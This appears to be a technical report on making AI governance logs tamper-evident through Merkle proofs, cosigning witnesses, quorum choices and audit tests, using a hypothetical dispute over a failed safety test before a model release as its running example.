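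A failed proof does not by itself establish fraud, because faulty software can also produce one. The C2SP specification allows a witness to keep a failed request with a valid operator signature as possible evidence. Two signed checkpoints with the same size but different roots do establish fraud, since an honest log cannot have both. If the sizes differ, anyone with the entries can recompute the root at the smaller size, and a court could order the operator to produce a valid proof. A companion specification, *tlog checkpoint*, forbids operators to sign two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect.

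*Agent Flight Recorder* reports a small test in which experimenters edited, deleted or reordered events at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events. A hash chain exposed every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions, but it missed changes to the final event because no later event followed it in the chain. Adding Merkle roots exposed those too. Neither method detected forks, which are alternative versions of the log with the same beginning, but comparing them with roots published elsewhere exposed all ten. The edits left all the other stored hashes unchanged, but a dishonest operator could recompute them. Detecting every edit and deletion by such an operator therefore also depends on someone outside holding the original roots.

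### What the witness cannot catch

A witness cannot detect entries that were false or missing from the start, including those lost to software faults. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found that an early build of NovaFabric had recorded no network calls, file events or human approvals in any real run, although the recording appeared to succeed. In a later test, NovaFabric's server returned a success code for 41,774 uploads but wrote nothing to its metadata database and logged no error.

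A witness accepts the first checkpoint it sees from a log without a proof, so it cannot detect whether the operator rewrote the log's history before then.

The witness does not hold the log entries. An operator can destroy the text of an entry and keep its hash, and every later consistency proof will still pass. An auditor will discover the loss only by asking for the entry. The checkpoint then shows that the entry existed, but nobody can recover its text.

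A thief with the operator's signing key and a copy of the log can add false entries and get them cosigned, after which the witness will refuse the operator's own version because it conflicts with the thief's. A thief with a witness's key can cosign a rewritten history and put any date on it, although copies of the genuine checkpoints held by others would contradict it. An operator that loses its key has to start a new log, which looks to outsiders just like an attempt to abandon the old one. The operator can reduce suspicion by making the old log's last cosigned checkpoint the first entry of the new one.

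### How often to send checkpoints

An operator can change an entry without detection until a witness signs a checkpoint that covers it. If the witness signs one every midnight, the company has 15 hours to alter the record of a failed test it logged at 9 a.m. on 3 March. If the witness had signed checkpoints only on 1 March and 8 March, the company could have rewritten every entry in the dispute without contradicting either one.

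*Agent Flight Recorder* sends its roots to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, instead of to a witness. It estimates how batch size affects fees and how long events stay open to edits, assuming one event per second and 100,000 events. The cheaper network in the last column settles its transactions on Ethereum in batches.

| Events per batch | Longest time open to edits | Fees on Ethereum | Fees on a cheaper network |
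|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The dollar figures depend on assumed prices, though the experimenters measured the computation each transaction needed on a test network. Making a checkpoint after a set number of events suits an agent that acts every second, but it is a poor rule for a log of human decisions. If a company records five decisions a day, the first decision in a batch of 100 stays open to change for about 20 days. A governance log needs checkpoints on a fixed schedule, such as hourly, and an extra one just before any step that somebody may later dispute. In the March case, that means a cosigned checkpoint between the approval and the release.

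Checkpoints take too little computation to justify long gaps between them. Beshane built and signed a Merkle tree over 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Pro. An operator may still delay for other reasons, such as wanting to see how events turn out before committing to a record of them, so someone outside has to watch for late checkpoints. If the operator and its customers agree on the schedule in advance, a missed checkpoint can itself count as a finding.

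Receipts protect individual entries during the gap. In Certificate Transparency, a log returns a signed timestamp as soon as it accepts a certificate, and the holder can later demand an inclusion proof. If the operator has dropped the entry, the signed timestamp is evidence against the operator. An outside laboratory could ask for such a receipt when it delivers a failed test result.

A receipt is also more reliable if the operator saves the entry to disk before issuing it, since a crash could otherwise erase an entry that already has a receipt. In Beshane's measurements, waiting for the disk raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut capacity from about 27,000 records a second to about 240. That may be too slow for some agents, but it hardly matters for a log of approvals and waivers.

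### Keeping the old checkpoints

The C2SP specification only requires a witness to keep the latest checkpoint for each log. The witness can use it to detect the next attempt to rewrite the log, but not to show when earlier entries were added. If the dispute reaches a court in October, the witness's latest checkpoint proves only that the approval was in the log by then. Proving that the approval was there on 4 March requires the checkpoint that the witness cosigned that day.

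The operator should keep every cosigned checkpoint, but it has an incentive to lose some of them, so customers, regulators or the witnesses should keep copies too. Even with large signatures, a year of hourly checkpoints takes up only tens of megabytes. Whoever keeps the checkpoints should also keep the public keys of the operator and the witnesses, because a court cannot use a signature unless it can establish whose key made it.

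Signatures may become easier to forge over time. A powerful enough quantum computer could forge the kinds most logs now use. The C2SP specification recommends that witnesses sign with ML-DSA-44, which is designed to resist such attacks. An operator that expects disputes decades later can also ask a witness to re-sign archived checkpoints with a newer method while the old signatures are still trustworthy.

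### Keeping entries private and erasing personal data

A hash hides a long, unpredictable document but not a short, guessable one, and Beshane warns of this for fields with few possible values. Anyone who has the hash of "Failed test, 3 March" and suspects what the entry says can hash "Passed test" and "Failed test" for each day of March and find the match in at most 62 attempts. This matters even if the operator never publishes the log, because inclusion proofs reveal hashes of neighbouring entries. In the toy example, the customer who checked the failed test also received the hash of the approval.

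To stop outsiders from guessing an entry from its hash, the operator adds a salt, a long random number, to the entry before hashing it. The operator stores the salt with the entry and gives both to any auditor checking it. Anyone else would have to guess the salt as well as the text, which is impractical if the salt is 32 random bytes. The operator still cannot change the entry later without changing the hash, because finding a different text and salt with the same hash is equally impractical.

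Salts also make erasure possible. If a person has a right to have their data erased, the operator destroys the text and the salt but leaves the hash in the tree. Every root and proof stays valid, and without the salt, nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess about the person.

*Agent Flight Recorder* uses encryption for a similar purpose, giving each event its own key so that an operator can disclose the keys to three events out of a thousand. Each event's key is derived from a batch key, and an auditor who obtained the batch key by court order could read the whole batch. To erase an event permanently, the operator must destroy or replace the batch key, because otherwise the operator could derive the event's key again. The log also keeps a hash of the unencrypted text, so guessable entries would still need a salt. Whether this kind of erasure satisfies European data protection law depends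 on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps data, and whether the remaining details (such as times and tool names) still identify a person.

A dishonest operator could also destroy the failed test result and say that it was protecting the tester's privacy. Giving each field its own salt weakens that excuse, because the operator can then erase the tester's name and keep the result. The operator can also record each erasure as a new entry that lists the position of the erased field, the reason and the person who approved it.

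NovaFabric scans each record for passwords and other secrets, removes what it finds and signs a list of the removals. An auditor can check that list without seeing the secrets, but cannot tell from it whether the scanner found everything. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's first valid check, the scanner missed the one planted secret in all ten runs because it did not support the secret's format. After he rebuilt the test and corrected three rules, the scanner removed all 14 supported types of secret and left nine harmless lookalikes in place.

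### Timestamps and blockchains as alternatives

An operator can also create an outside record of its log by using a timestamp authority, which signs any hash it receives along with the date, or by writing the log's root hash to a public blockchain. Witnesses, timestamp authorities and blockchains differ most in how they handle an operator that has two versions of its log.

| | Witness | Timestamp authority | Public blockchain |
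|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to a new checkpoint | The witness compares it with the last one before signing | The authority signs it with the date | The network stores it with the date |
| If the operator submits two conflicting histories | The witness signs only one | The authority signs both | The network may store both, but anyone can see which came first |
| What readers must know beforehand | The witness's key, and the log's name and key | The authority's key | Which account on the blockchain belongs to the operator |
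| Main weakness | The witness may collude with the operator or close down | The operator can choose later which version to show | Fees, and gaps when the network is unavailable |

On 5 March, for example, the company could send a timestamp authority the roots of two logs, one that contains the failed test and one that doesn't. Both timestamps would be genuine, and the company could later use whichever version suited it. A timestamp proves that a version existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only one. Adding a timestamp to a witnessed log is still useful, because it takes little effort and supplies a date from a second clock.

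A blockchain makes that trick harder to hide if readers know which account to check. *Agent Flight Recorder* treats the first root that an operator's account files for a batch as valid, and any later conflicting root as evidence of misconduct. The paper argues that, of the five methods it compares, only a blockchain lets anyone verify a record without first agreeing on whom to trust. That overstates the difference, because readers still have to learn from the operator which account to check, and an operator could keep a second log under an undisclosed account. The comparison also leaves out logs with independent witnesses.

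The paper acknowledges that a transparency log or a timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have already agreed on an auditor. Most governance logs have known readers, such as customers and a regulator, who can agree on witnesses in a contract, so a witness is a better choice for them than a blockchain. A blockchain makes more sense when companies that never planned to rely on each other's records end up in a dispute, though the operator must have filed its roots before the dispute began.

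### The 2026 designs for AI records

Several designs published in 2026 apply these methods to records of AI systems. Their developers have tested much less than the full designs contain.

| Design | Methods it combines | What its developers tested | What is untested or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovaFabric | Signatures, timestamps, a Merkle log and witnesses | Three kinds of tampering, all rejected | The witnesses, and checking by an independently built program |
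| Agent Flight Recorder | A hash chain, Merkle trees and a blockchain | Four kinds of tampering in an artificial log, and 100 transactions on a test network | A comparison with witnesses or timestamps |
| RuntimeGuard-AI, Beshane's receipt system | Signed receipts and signed Merkle roots | Speed, recovery after crashes, and rejection of altered records | A witness, so forks and rollbacks can go undetected |
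| PunkGo, Zhang's recorder for agents on personal computers | A Merkle log, limits on what agents may change, and human approvals | Attacks by agents, speed and proof sizes | Outside comparison of roots |
| VAP, a proposed framework | Requirements for Merkle trees and outside copies of the root | Nothing | A protocol to implement |

NovaFabric is the only one of these whose software includes witnesses. Its three tampering tests changed a recorded field, removed the seal and altered the timestamp. Seyedkazemi Ardebili labels the witness feature experimental and reports no evaluation of it, so there is no evidence yet of how it would respond to a split view. NovaFabric also requires different signing keys for proposing and approving a promotion, such as a move into production. An outsider can check that the keys differ, but one person may hold both.

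Zhang designed PunkGo to protect a computer's owner from the agents that run on it, and those agents cannot alter the log. But someone with full control of the computer can stop the recorder, edit the database and rebuild the whole tree. The operator of a governance log has that control. PunkGo can export its roots, so an operator could send them to a witness, but Zhang had not built that link.

*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) is at the earliest stage, with an architecture but no protocol. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expires in January 2027. It would have operators regularly publish their roots to systems they don't control, such as timestamp services or blockchains, so that nobody could rebuild a whole log unnoticed. That part is sound, although an operator who used only a timestamp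 service could still prepare two histories.

Merkle inclusion and consistency proofs can expose the removal of an entry after a checkpoint has covered it, but not an event that nobody logged, as Zhao and colleagues prove. Kamimura's draft therefore goes too far when it says that auditors should be able to prove they have received every record and that these proofs make selective omission detectable. The sequence numbers it suggests as a further safeguard do not help if the operator assigns them. *Agent Flight Recorder* is more careful and lists completeness as something it does not try to provide. A customer comparing such products should ask which outside party already holds a copy of the root, and since when.

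## Choosing witnesses and how many must sign

A witness's program accepts or refuses each checkpoint by a fixed rule, so any organisation with a server could run one. The choice of organisation matters when someone asks it to override the program. Suppose the company in the March dispute says a failed disk has damaged the log, and asks its witness to delete the saved checkpoint and accept the restored copy as new. The story may be true, but the restored copy could be missing the failed test, and the witness would have no way to detect that after deleting its checkpoint. The witness should refuse, and the company should start a new log under a new name.

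A dishonest witness can cosign two conflicting versions of a log, or refuse to sign an honest one so that readers never get the cosignatures they require. Readers therefore want witnesses that have a reason to refuse false checkpoints, that the operator cannot easily pressure, and that will still exist when a dispute reaches court.

### The candidates

The entries below are judgements about typical organisations, and a particular contract or source of funding could change them.

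| Candidate | Reason to refuse a false checkpoint | How the operator could press it | Technical ability | Staying power | Record as a witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Scholarly reputation | Research grants and donated computing | High in some departments | The university lasts, but a project may end with its grant | Similar work |
| Civil society groups | Many exist to expose misconduct | Donations and legal threats | Uneven | Often weak | None known |
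| Log operators in witness networks | Their own logs depend on public trust | Little, unless the operator is a large customer | Highest | Good where they commit to a date | Yes |
| Cloud companies | Trust among their other customers | The operator's spending | High | Good, but they drop unprofitable services | Similar work |
| Rival AI developers | They gain from exposing a competitor | Mutual favours | High | Good while both stay in business | None known |
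| Insurers | A rewritten log could hide a reason not to pay | Premiums | Most would hire a contractor | Ends with the policy | None known |
| Regulators and AI security institutes | A public duty | Lobbying, and control of access to models | High in institutes, uneven in regulators | Long, but governments change their remits | None known |
| Foreign governments | Little stake in protecting the operator | Investment and diplomatic pressure | High in many countries | Long, but relations can break down | None known |

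Operators of existing transparency logs have the most experience. Google's TrustFabric team runs both Certificate Transparency logs and witnesses, as do several smaller operators. Apple already holds certificate log operators to a similar standard, requiring them never to show conflicting views of a log and to keep it available 99% of the time. These requirements don't cover logs that an operator only witnesses, but a firm caught cosigning a false checkpoint would struggle to maintain trust in its own logs.

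Among cloud companies, Cloudflare has done the work most similar to witnessing AI logs. As an independent third party, it verifies proofs about WhatsApp's directory of the public keys that users' phones need for encrypted messages. But a cloud company is a poor witness if it hosts the operator's models or owns part of the operator.

The nearest university example is Starling Lab's *Witness Servers* (2024), a Stanford project with Harvard's Library Innovation Lab among its partners. Its servers capture the same web page at the same time and sign their captures so that investigators can later use the page as evidence. Those signatures attest to content, which a log witness's signature doesn't, but the project suggests that academic institutions may be willing to sign other people's evidence. A university library would probably make a better witness than a research group, because libraries expect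 to keep records for decades.

Rival AI developers have a strong commercial reason to expose each other. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) suggested similar arrangements, in which the companies that issue website certificates could cosign each other's certificates and a country's banks could jointly witness the ledger of a national cryptocurrency. But a rival might refuse sound checkpoints to cause trouble, or agree with the operator that neither will look too closely at the other. It would also learn the log's size from every checkpoint, and a burst of new entries may mean that a release is near. Including one rival among ten witnesses seems reasonable, but including five would be risky.

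Whether an insurer wants an honest log depends on the dispute. If the company claims on its policy, the insurer wants an honest log, since it may show that the company ignored a failed test. If a customer sues the company and the insurer would have to pay the damages, both the company and the insurer benefit if the log omits the failed test. An insurer is therefore a weak witness for customers who sue the company.

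Regulators have less reason to side with the operator, though a government that buys the company's models may not want a scandal about them. AI security institutes have the skills, but those that rely on developers for early access to models could lose it by refusing to sign a checkpoint.

The case for using foreign governments as witnesses is that other candidates may give in to coercion. Syta and colleagues warn that an attacker could coerce log operators. A government could do so by secret order, forcing the company and every domestic witness to accept an altered log and keep quiet about it. A witness abroad would be harder to coerce. But many operators would object to sending even hashes to a foreign government, and a university or log operator in another country provides most of the same protection with less political trouble.

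In Syta and colleagues' design, the organisation that issues the signed statements chooses and publishes its own group of witnesses. For a governance log, the readers should have at least a veto over the choice, because an operator that expects trouble will choose friendly witnesses. Readers should also be able to remove a witness if its ownership changes. As transparency.dev points out, trusting a third party includes trusting whoever controls it in the future.

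### How many cosignatures to require

Suppose there are *n* witnesses, *f* of them dishonest, and a reader relies on a checkpoint only if it has at least *k* cosignatures. The operator wants to show one version of its log to a customer and another to a regulator, each with at least *k* cosignatures.

Each of the *n* − *f* honest witnesses signs only one of the two versions, while each of the *f* dishonest ones will sign both, so the operator can collect *n* + *f* cosignatures in all. It needs *k* on each version, or 2*k* in total, so the split view fails if *k* > (*n* + *f*)/2.

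The dishonest witnesses could instead refuse to sign anything. The log then keeps working only if the honest witnesses can reach the quorum without them, so *k* must be at most *n* − *f*. Both conditions can hold only if (*n* + *f*)/2 is less than *n* − *f*, which simplifies to *n* > 3*f*.

With ten witnesses, three of them dishonest, the operator can collect at most 13 cosignatures across the two versions. Two quorums of seven need 14, so the split view fails. The seven honest witnesses can also reach the quorum by themselves if the other three refuse to sign.

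If three of nine witnesses are dishonest, no quorum size can prevent both a split view and a stalled log. The six honest witnesses will each sign only one version of the log, but the three dishonest ones can sign both, so the operator can collect 12 cosignatures, six for each version. A quorum of six therefore allows a split view. A quorum of seven prevents it, but the dishonest witnesses can then stop the log by refusing to sign, because only six honest witnesses remain.

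The same count applies if the operator rewrites the log later. If some witnesses sign the original log in March and the operator asks for signatures on a rewritten one in April, every honest witness that signed the original will refuse. The operator can get signatures only from dishonest witnesses and any honest ones that did not sign the original.

On the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source project for logging software signatures, Niels Möller warned that a majority of witnesses can be too small a quorum. If readers require five signatures out of eight, two dishonest witnesses are enough for a split view, because the six honest ones can divide into two groups of three and the dishonest two can sign with both. He also pointed out that a log needs at least four witnesses, with a quorum of three, to tolerate one dishonest witness.

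Readers can choose a higher quorum if they fear collusion more than delay. For ten witnesses, the choices are as follows.

| Cosignatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Missing witnesses that stop the log |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

Honest witnesses can also fail to sign, such as when a server fails or a key expires. A service that distributes urgent software updates cannot wait long for them, but a company can usually delay a model release by a few hours. Requiring eight of ten witnesses to sign is therefore sensible for many governance logs. Requiring all ten would give every witness, including the rival, a veto.

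An operator with ten witnesses can attach their signatures one after another, without special cryptography. Syta and colleagues consider this practical for tens or perhaps a few hundred witnesses. For larger groups they built CoSi, which combines all the signatures into one of about 100 bytes. In their tests, more than 8,000 witnesses signed in about two seconds. With more than 3,000 witnesses, even 1,000 colluding ones could not produce a split view, but a company would have trouble finding that many willing organisations.

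The arithmetic assumes that all readers use the same list of witnesses. In another message to the Sigsum list, Niels Möller considered a reader and a monitor who rely on entirely different witnesses. The operator could show each of them, and their witnesses, a different version of the log without anyone noticing, even if every witness was honest. He suggested making the operator commit to a checkpoint before it knows which witness is asking. The C2SP protocol doesn't work this way, because the operator chooses where to send each checkpoint. The contract or regulation that relies on a governance log should therefore specify one list of witnesses for everyone.

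That list will change over the years. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes how the project gives each combination of logs, witnesses and quorum a name and doesn't change its contents after release. New witnesses go into a new policy, so a proof that passed once will still pass under the old policy. A contract could do the same and set a date after which new checkpoints must meet the new policy. Without that date, an operator could keep using an old list whose witnesses had become less reliable.

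### Witnesses that count as one

The number *f* is meant to count separate failures. If one person can control four witnesses, a single bribe or break-in makes all four dishonest. In the example with ten witnesses and a quorum of seven, that is enough for a split view.

According to transparency.dev, custodians look after the ArmoredWitness network's 15 small signing devices, but a single "reputational unit", Google's TrustFabric team, backs the network. Anyone can inspect the devices' software, and a public log records updates to it, so outsiders might spot a malicious update. Even so, a reader who requires signatures from eight of the 15 devices depends mainly on one team. Sigsum's first production policy has a similar weakness, as Rudberg acknowledges, because the three companies that run its three witnesses have the same parent company.

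Running witnesses on different cloud providers doesn't make them independent of their owner. Coproduct's *Split-Trust* explains how to run three witnesses on three different clouds and require two of them to sign. This protects the owner if one cloud fails or someone breaks into it. It doesn't reassure a sceptical customer, because the owner holds all three keys and can make the witnesses sign anything.

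Ten witnesses with independent owners may still all run on servers rented from one cloud provider. An outage there would stop all ten from signing, and someone with enough control over the provider's machines might be able to copy their keys. Witnesses are also exposed to the same courts if they share a country and the same bugs if they share software. Readers should group the witnesses by owner, then by cloud provider, country and software, and check each time that enough witnesses would remain to meet the quorum if the largest group were lost. Syta and colleagues note that acceptance rules can take account of groups, so a reader could count all the witnesses of one owner as a single vote.

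Choosing civil society groups as witnesses takes particular care because a small group might ask a log operator to run its witness. If the operator also holds the witness's key, the two organisations count as one.

The reader's software also has to count correctly. Sigstore is a public system for signing software and logging the signatures, which other programs check with a library called sigstore-go. A program could require records from two or more logs, so that an attacker would have to compromise several. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), the library counted log entries instead of logs, so an attacker who compromised one log could meet the requirement by forging several entries at different positions. The library had a similar flaw with certificate logs, where one log's signed timestamps could count more than once.

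OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the severity at 5.9 out of 10 and lists every release from 0.1.0 to 1.1.4 as affected, with a fix in 1.2.0. Cosign, another Sigstore program, was unaffected only because it requires a single log and so never had this protection. Although the flaw concerned logs, software that counts witnesses could make the same mistake. A reader can test for this by giving the software a checkpoint with seven cosignatures from one witness, which it should reject.

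A short list of unrelated witnesses can be safer than a long one. A log operator, a foreign university library, a rival developer and an association of the company's customers could serve as four witnesses with a quorum of three. They could still reach that quorum if any one of them failed, whereas a list of ten with a quorum of seven could miss its quorum if four witnesses shared a cloud provider that went down.

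### Why witnesses need monitors

Even a perfect set of witnesses would not have caught the wrongly issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public Cloudflare service that translates website names into numerical addresses. A certificate for 1.1.1.1 lets a server prove that it is Cloudflare's service, so only Cloudflare should be able to get one. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong addresses.

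| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2024 | Fina issues the first certificate and revokes it 33 minutes later |
| 26 August 2025 | Fina issues the twelfth |
| 1 September 2025 | Someone asks about a suspicious certificate on Hacker News, a discussion site |
| 2 and 3 September 2025 | Cloudflare receives two reports through its disclosure programme and misjudges both |
| 3 September 2025 | A message to a public mailing list reaches the right team, which declares an incident about an hour later |
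| 4 September 2025 | Fina revokes the certificates that are still valid |

Fina had put the unauthorised certificates in public Certificate Transparency logs, where anyone could have seen them, but nobody publicly questioned them until more than 18 months after the first was issued. The failure was in checking the logs. More cosignatures would only have confirmed that the certificates were in the logs and that nobody had removed them.

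Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, since it runs such logs and a monitor that alerts customers when someone wrongly issues a certificate for their domains. It gives three reasons for missing Fina's certificates. Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Its filtering was too weak for the number of certificates it handles, and staff could not keep up by hand. Because the alerts were too noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. It also calls the discovery lucky, because most programs that use such services don't require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have left them out of the logs.

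A stranger could spot the certificates because certificate logs are public, but most governance logs will be private, so the operator and its customers have to appoint a monitor by name and give it access to the entries. The monitor should start with a few precise rules, because people stop reading alerts that are usually harmless. The two misjudged reports show that the alert also has to reach someone who understands it. The operator can test this every few months by adding a clearly labelled entry that breaks a rule and timing how long someone takes to call.

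### Public witness networks in 2026

Several organisations now run witnesses that any log can ask to use, but most of these witnesses are still for testing or staging, the trial period before full service.

| Organisation | What it runs | What it commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Google's TrustFabric team | One development witness and one staging witness | Best effort, with a production witness in preparation as of April 2026 |
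| IPng Networks | One testing witness and one staging witness | Best effort until December 2029, with no launch date for a production witness |
| Geomys | One staging witness | Operation "for the foreseeable future", with nobody on call |
| Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis | The three witnesses in Sigsum's first production policy | Not a general service commitment |

Google warns users not to rely on its development witness for any purpose, since the team may reset it or replace its key without notice. The staging witness is more stable. Google invites anyone who needs a guaranteed level of service to contact it, and an operator with contractual duties would have to do so. If the operator pays for that guarantee, it gains some influence over the witness, which is the same problem that arises when operators pay their auditors.

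Witnesses are unlikely to run short of capacity. *Certificate Transparency*, by the small network operator IPng Networks, describes load tests of the company's staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. If 50,000 companies each sent one checkpoint an hour, the witness would receive only about 14 requests a second. IPng renews its commitments yearly so that each witness always has at least three years of support left. It also replaces the witnesses' keys every year, so an archive of checkpoints needs each year's public keys.

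A court might want something more dependable than the staging witnesses. Geomys's *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users to expect bugs, because the witness runs the latest development version of Geomys's software. Its keys are ordinary files on an encrypted disk that staff unlock by hand when the machine starts. IPng uses a different program, TrustFabric's OmniWitness, so a list that includes both organisations at least avoids dependence on one program.

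To join, an operator asks to have its log added to one of the lists at witness-network.org. Participating witnesses update their copies of the lists automatically, and Geomys does so every 15 minutes. An operator of a governance log could start with the testing list now to check whether its software produces valid proofs. For records that may end up in court, it should also contract with a few witnesses that promise to keep running and to archive what they sign.

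### The nearest AI examples

Apple and Meta already use transparency logs for AI services, although the logs record software builds and similar technical items. Both companies' systems process private data on servers whose hardware can prove which software is running. Before sending any data, a phone checks that the server's software is in a log.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. Willison (2024) quotes the company's promise to list every production build in an append-only log and to have its devices refuse servers that run anything else. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* extends the system to Google's data centres and adds an append-only ledger of the hardware there. Apple publishes the software for inspection and gives outside researchers access to working servers. The announcement names no outside party that keeps or cosigns these records, so a reader worried about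 a split view would need to find out whether such a party exists. An outside auditor also examines how Apple sets up and protects the servers, but does not assess the performance or integrity of its AI services.

Meta went further for WhatsApp and had an outside company, Cloudflare, keep the log. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a service that can summarise messages without Meta being able to read them. Before Meta puts a new build into use, it sends the build's hash to Cloudflare, which adds the hash to the log and returns a signature. WhatsApp includes the public key for checking that signature. The phone will not connect to a server if the signature is missing or out of date, or if Meta has since revoked the build. Meta publishes a new list of revoked builds every three hours, and the signature on each list expires after 24 hours.

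This arrangement depends on one outside company as the only signer, so *n* is 1 and *f* has to be 0. Meta explains in a footnote that Cloudflare keeps a simple log without a Merkle tree, so outsiders cannot ask for the short consistency proofs a witness would use. Someone who suspected Cloudflare of changing the log would have to compare it with an older copy.

Outsiders also cannot see everything behind the hashes. Meta releases the programs to eligible researchers but keeps the models and system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) private. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), from a security assessment that Meta commissioned, confirms that Cloudflare logs hashes of the prompts. A researcher can learn that Meta changed a prompt on a certain day, but not whether the new instructions call for different behavior. Trail of Bits, another security firm, found that outside reviewers could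 not rebuild the system's images and rated this a high-severity problem. Without rebuilding an image from its source code, reviewers cannot confirm that the logged hash belongs to the code they have read.

Neither company's log records who approved a build, what the safety tests found or whether anyone granted a waiver. In the March dispute, such a log could show which version of the model's software was running on 5 March, but not when staff saw the failed test.

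The rule that stops the phones from using unlogged software would also work for decisions. A company could set up its deployment system to reject any model whose approval is not in a checkpoint with enough cosignatures. The company could then not release a model first and write the approval afterward. It could still leave the failed test out of the approval, so the deployment system should also check that the approval lists the outside laboratory's reports, as required by the release policy suggested earlier.

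## Testing whether entries are true, as financial auditors do

Financial auditors also have to judge records that the audited company wrote itself. The International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues, describe how. The board's ISAE 3000, which would apply to a governance log, covers how to accept the work, gather evidence and report. But it prescribes few specific tests, so an auditor of AI systems would have to borrow most tests from the ISAs.

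### What a log claims without spelling it out

A company that reports €10 million of sales for last year implies that the sales happened, that it left none out and that they all belong to that year. Auditors call these implied claims assertions. The IAASB's *Proposed ISA 315 (Revised)* (2019) defines them as representations, "explicit or otherwise", that management makes by presenting its accounts as properly prepared. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, reproduces the list from the final standard. The table applies five of these assertions to a governance log.

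| Assertion | In the accounts | In a governance log | A test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The recorded sales happened | The named person gave the recorded approval | Start from the approval and look for the login record and messages behind it |
| Completeness | No sale is missing | Every failed test, waiver and release is in the log | Start from an outside laboratory's list of reports and look for each one in the log |
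| Accuracy | The amounts are right | The entry gives the right model version and test score | Recalculate the score from the test's raw output |
| Cut-off | Each sale is in the right year | Each event is on the right side of the release date | Compare the test server's times with witnessed checkpoints |
| Valuation | Debts and stock appear at a fair amount | The log grades the seriousness of a failed test fairly | Ask a second specialist to grade the same result without seeing the first grade |

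Auditors test occurrence, meaning whether logged events really happened, by starting from a log entry and looking for evidence behind it. In the March dispute, an auditor could trace the approval of 4 March to genuine emails this way and still not know whether a failed test was missing from the log. Looking for a missing test is a check of completeness, and the auditor has to start it from evidence outside the log.

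The dispute is mostly about cut-off, which is whether events are recorded in the correct period. Companies that want to meet a yearly sales target sometimes record January's sales in December, and a company that wants to launch on time has a similar reason to record a failed test after the release.

Valuation is the hardest assertion to carry over to AI logs. A customer may owe a company €1 million, but the debt is worth much less if the customer is nearly bankrupt. Accounting rules explain how to estimate that loss. A company could likewise log a failed safety test on the right day but grade it "low severity". Two specialists may disagree about that grade, and there is no accounting rule to settle the disagreement.

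### Deciding where to look and what matters

An auditor cannot check everything, so they first assess where the record is most likely to be wrong. The IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)* governs this step, and a companion standard, ISA 330, covers the tests designed in response. For a governance log, the auditor would look for places where a false entry is tempting and easy to make. These include approvals in the last days before an announced launch, waivers that follow a failed test, scores just above the pass mark and entries from administrator accounts. Financial auditors also assume in every audit that senior managers, however honest they seem, may override the company's controls. An auditor of AI systems should do the same, since the people who want a release are often the ones who approve it.

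The auditor must also decide which errors matter. Under ISA 320, an error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions that readers base on the accounts. Auditors often start from a threshold such as 5% of profit before tax, which is €2 million for a company with a pre-tax profit of €40 million. A smaller error may still be material because of its nature, for example if it conceals a bribe.

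Errors in a governance log can't be added up in a common unit, as financial errors can be in euros. A hundred approvals filed an hour late may matter less than one release that went ahead despite a failed safety test. The auditor and the log's readers could agree in advance that some breaches are material even if they happen once, such as an undisclosed waiver or a failing report that the approver ignored. Others could become material above a set rate, such as when more than 1% of approvals lack a written reason.

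This is less strict than the rule for auditable claims, under which a single genuine violation contradicts the claim that every action met a policy. Zhao and colleagues do not cover materiality, sampling or auditor independence, which they say a professional engagement would have to address. A company that wants to allow for minor lapses should say so in its claim before the audit starts.

### Testing the controls

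A control is a procedure that prevents or catches errors, such as a rule that two people must sign large payments. If a control worked throughout the year, the auditor can check fewer individual payments.

The deployment system suggested earlier, which rejects any model without a witnessed approval, is a control of this kind. An auditor could test it by trying to deploy a harmless dummy model with no approval, then with an approval for a different model. Both attempts should fail. The auditor would also ask who can switch the check off, and examine each time someone did. If the system's software changed during the year, a successful test in June is poor evidence that the check worked in February.

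ISA 330 requires some direct testing of every material class of transactions, however well the controls work. Direct testing makes sense for a log too, because the deployment system can show that an approval existed but not that the approver had considered the evidence.

### Tracing one approval

Suppose the auditor selects the approval of 4 March for direct testing. The work could go as follows.

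1. Obtain the entry with an inclusion proof for a checkpoint that a witness cosigned on 4 March. This establishes that the entry existed then in its present form.
2. Compare the model hash in the entry with the hash of the model that the servers loaded on 5 March.
3. Find the login record for the approval and check whether anyone else, such as an assistant, could use the head of deployment's account.
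4. Retrieve the evaluation report that the approval cites, in the version that existed on 4 March, and check when the head of deployment's account opened it.
5. Recalculate the report's main score from the raw test output and rerun a few of the test cases.
6. Ask the outside laboratory directly which reports it had sent by then.
7. Interview the head of deployment about what the report contained and which result would have stopped the release.

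ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence, identifies seven audit procedures, as Burke notes in *External Confirmations*. The steps above use five of them: inspecting records, recalculating figures, repeating a procedure, getting confirmation from outside and asking questions.

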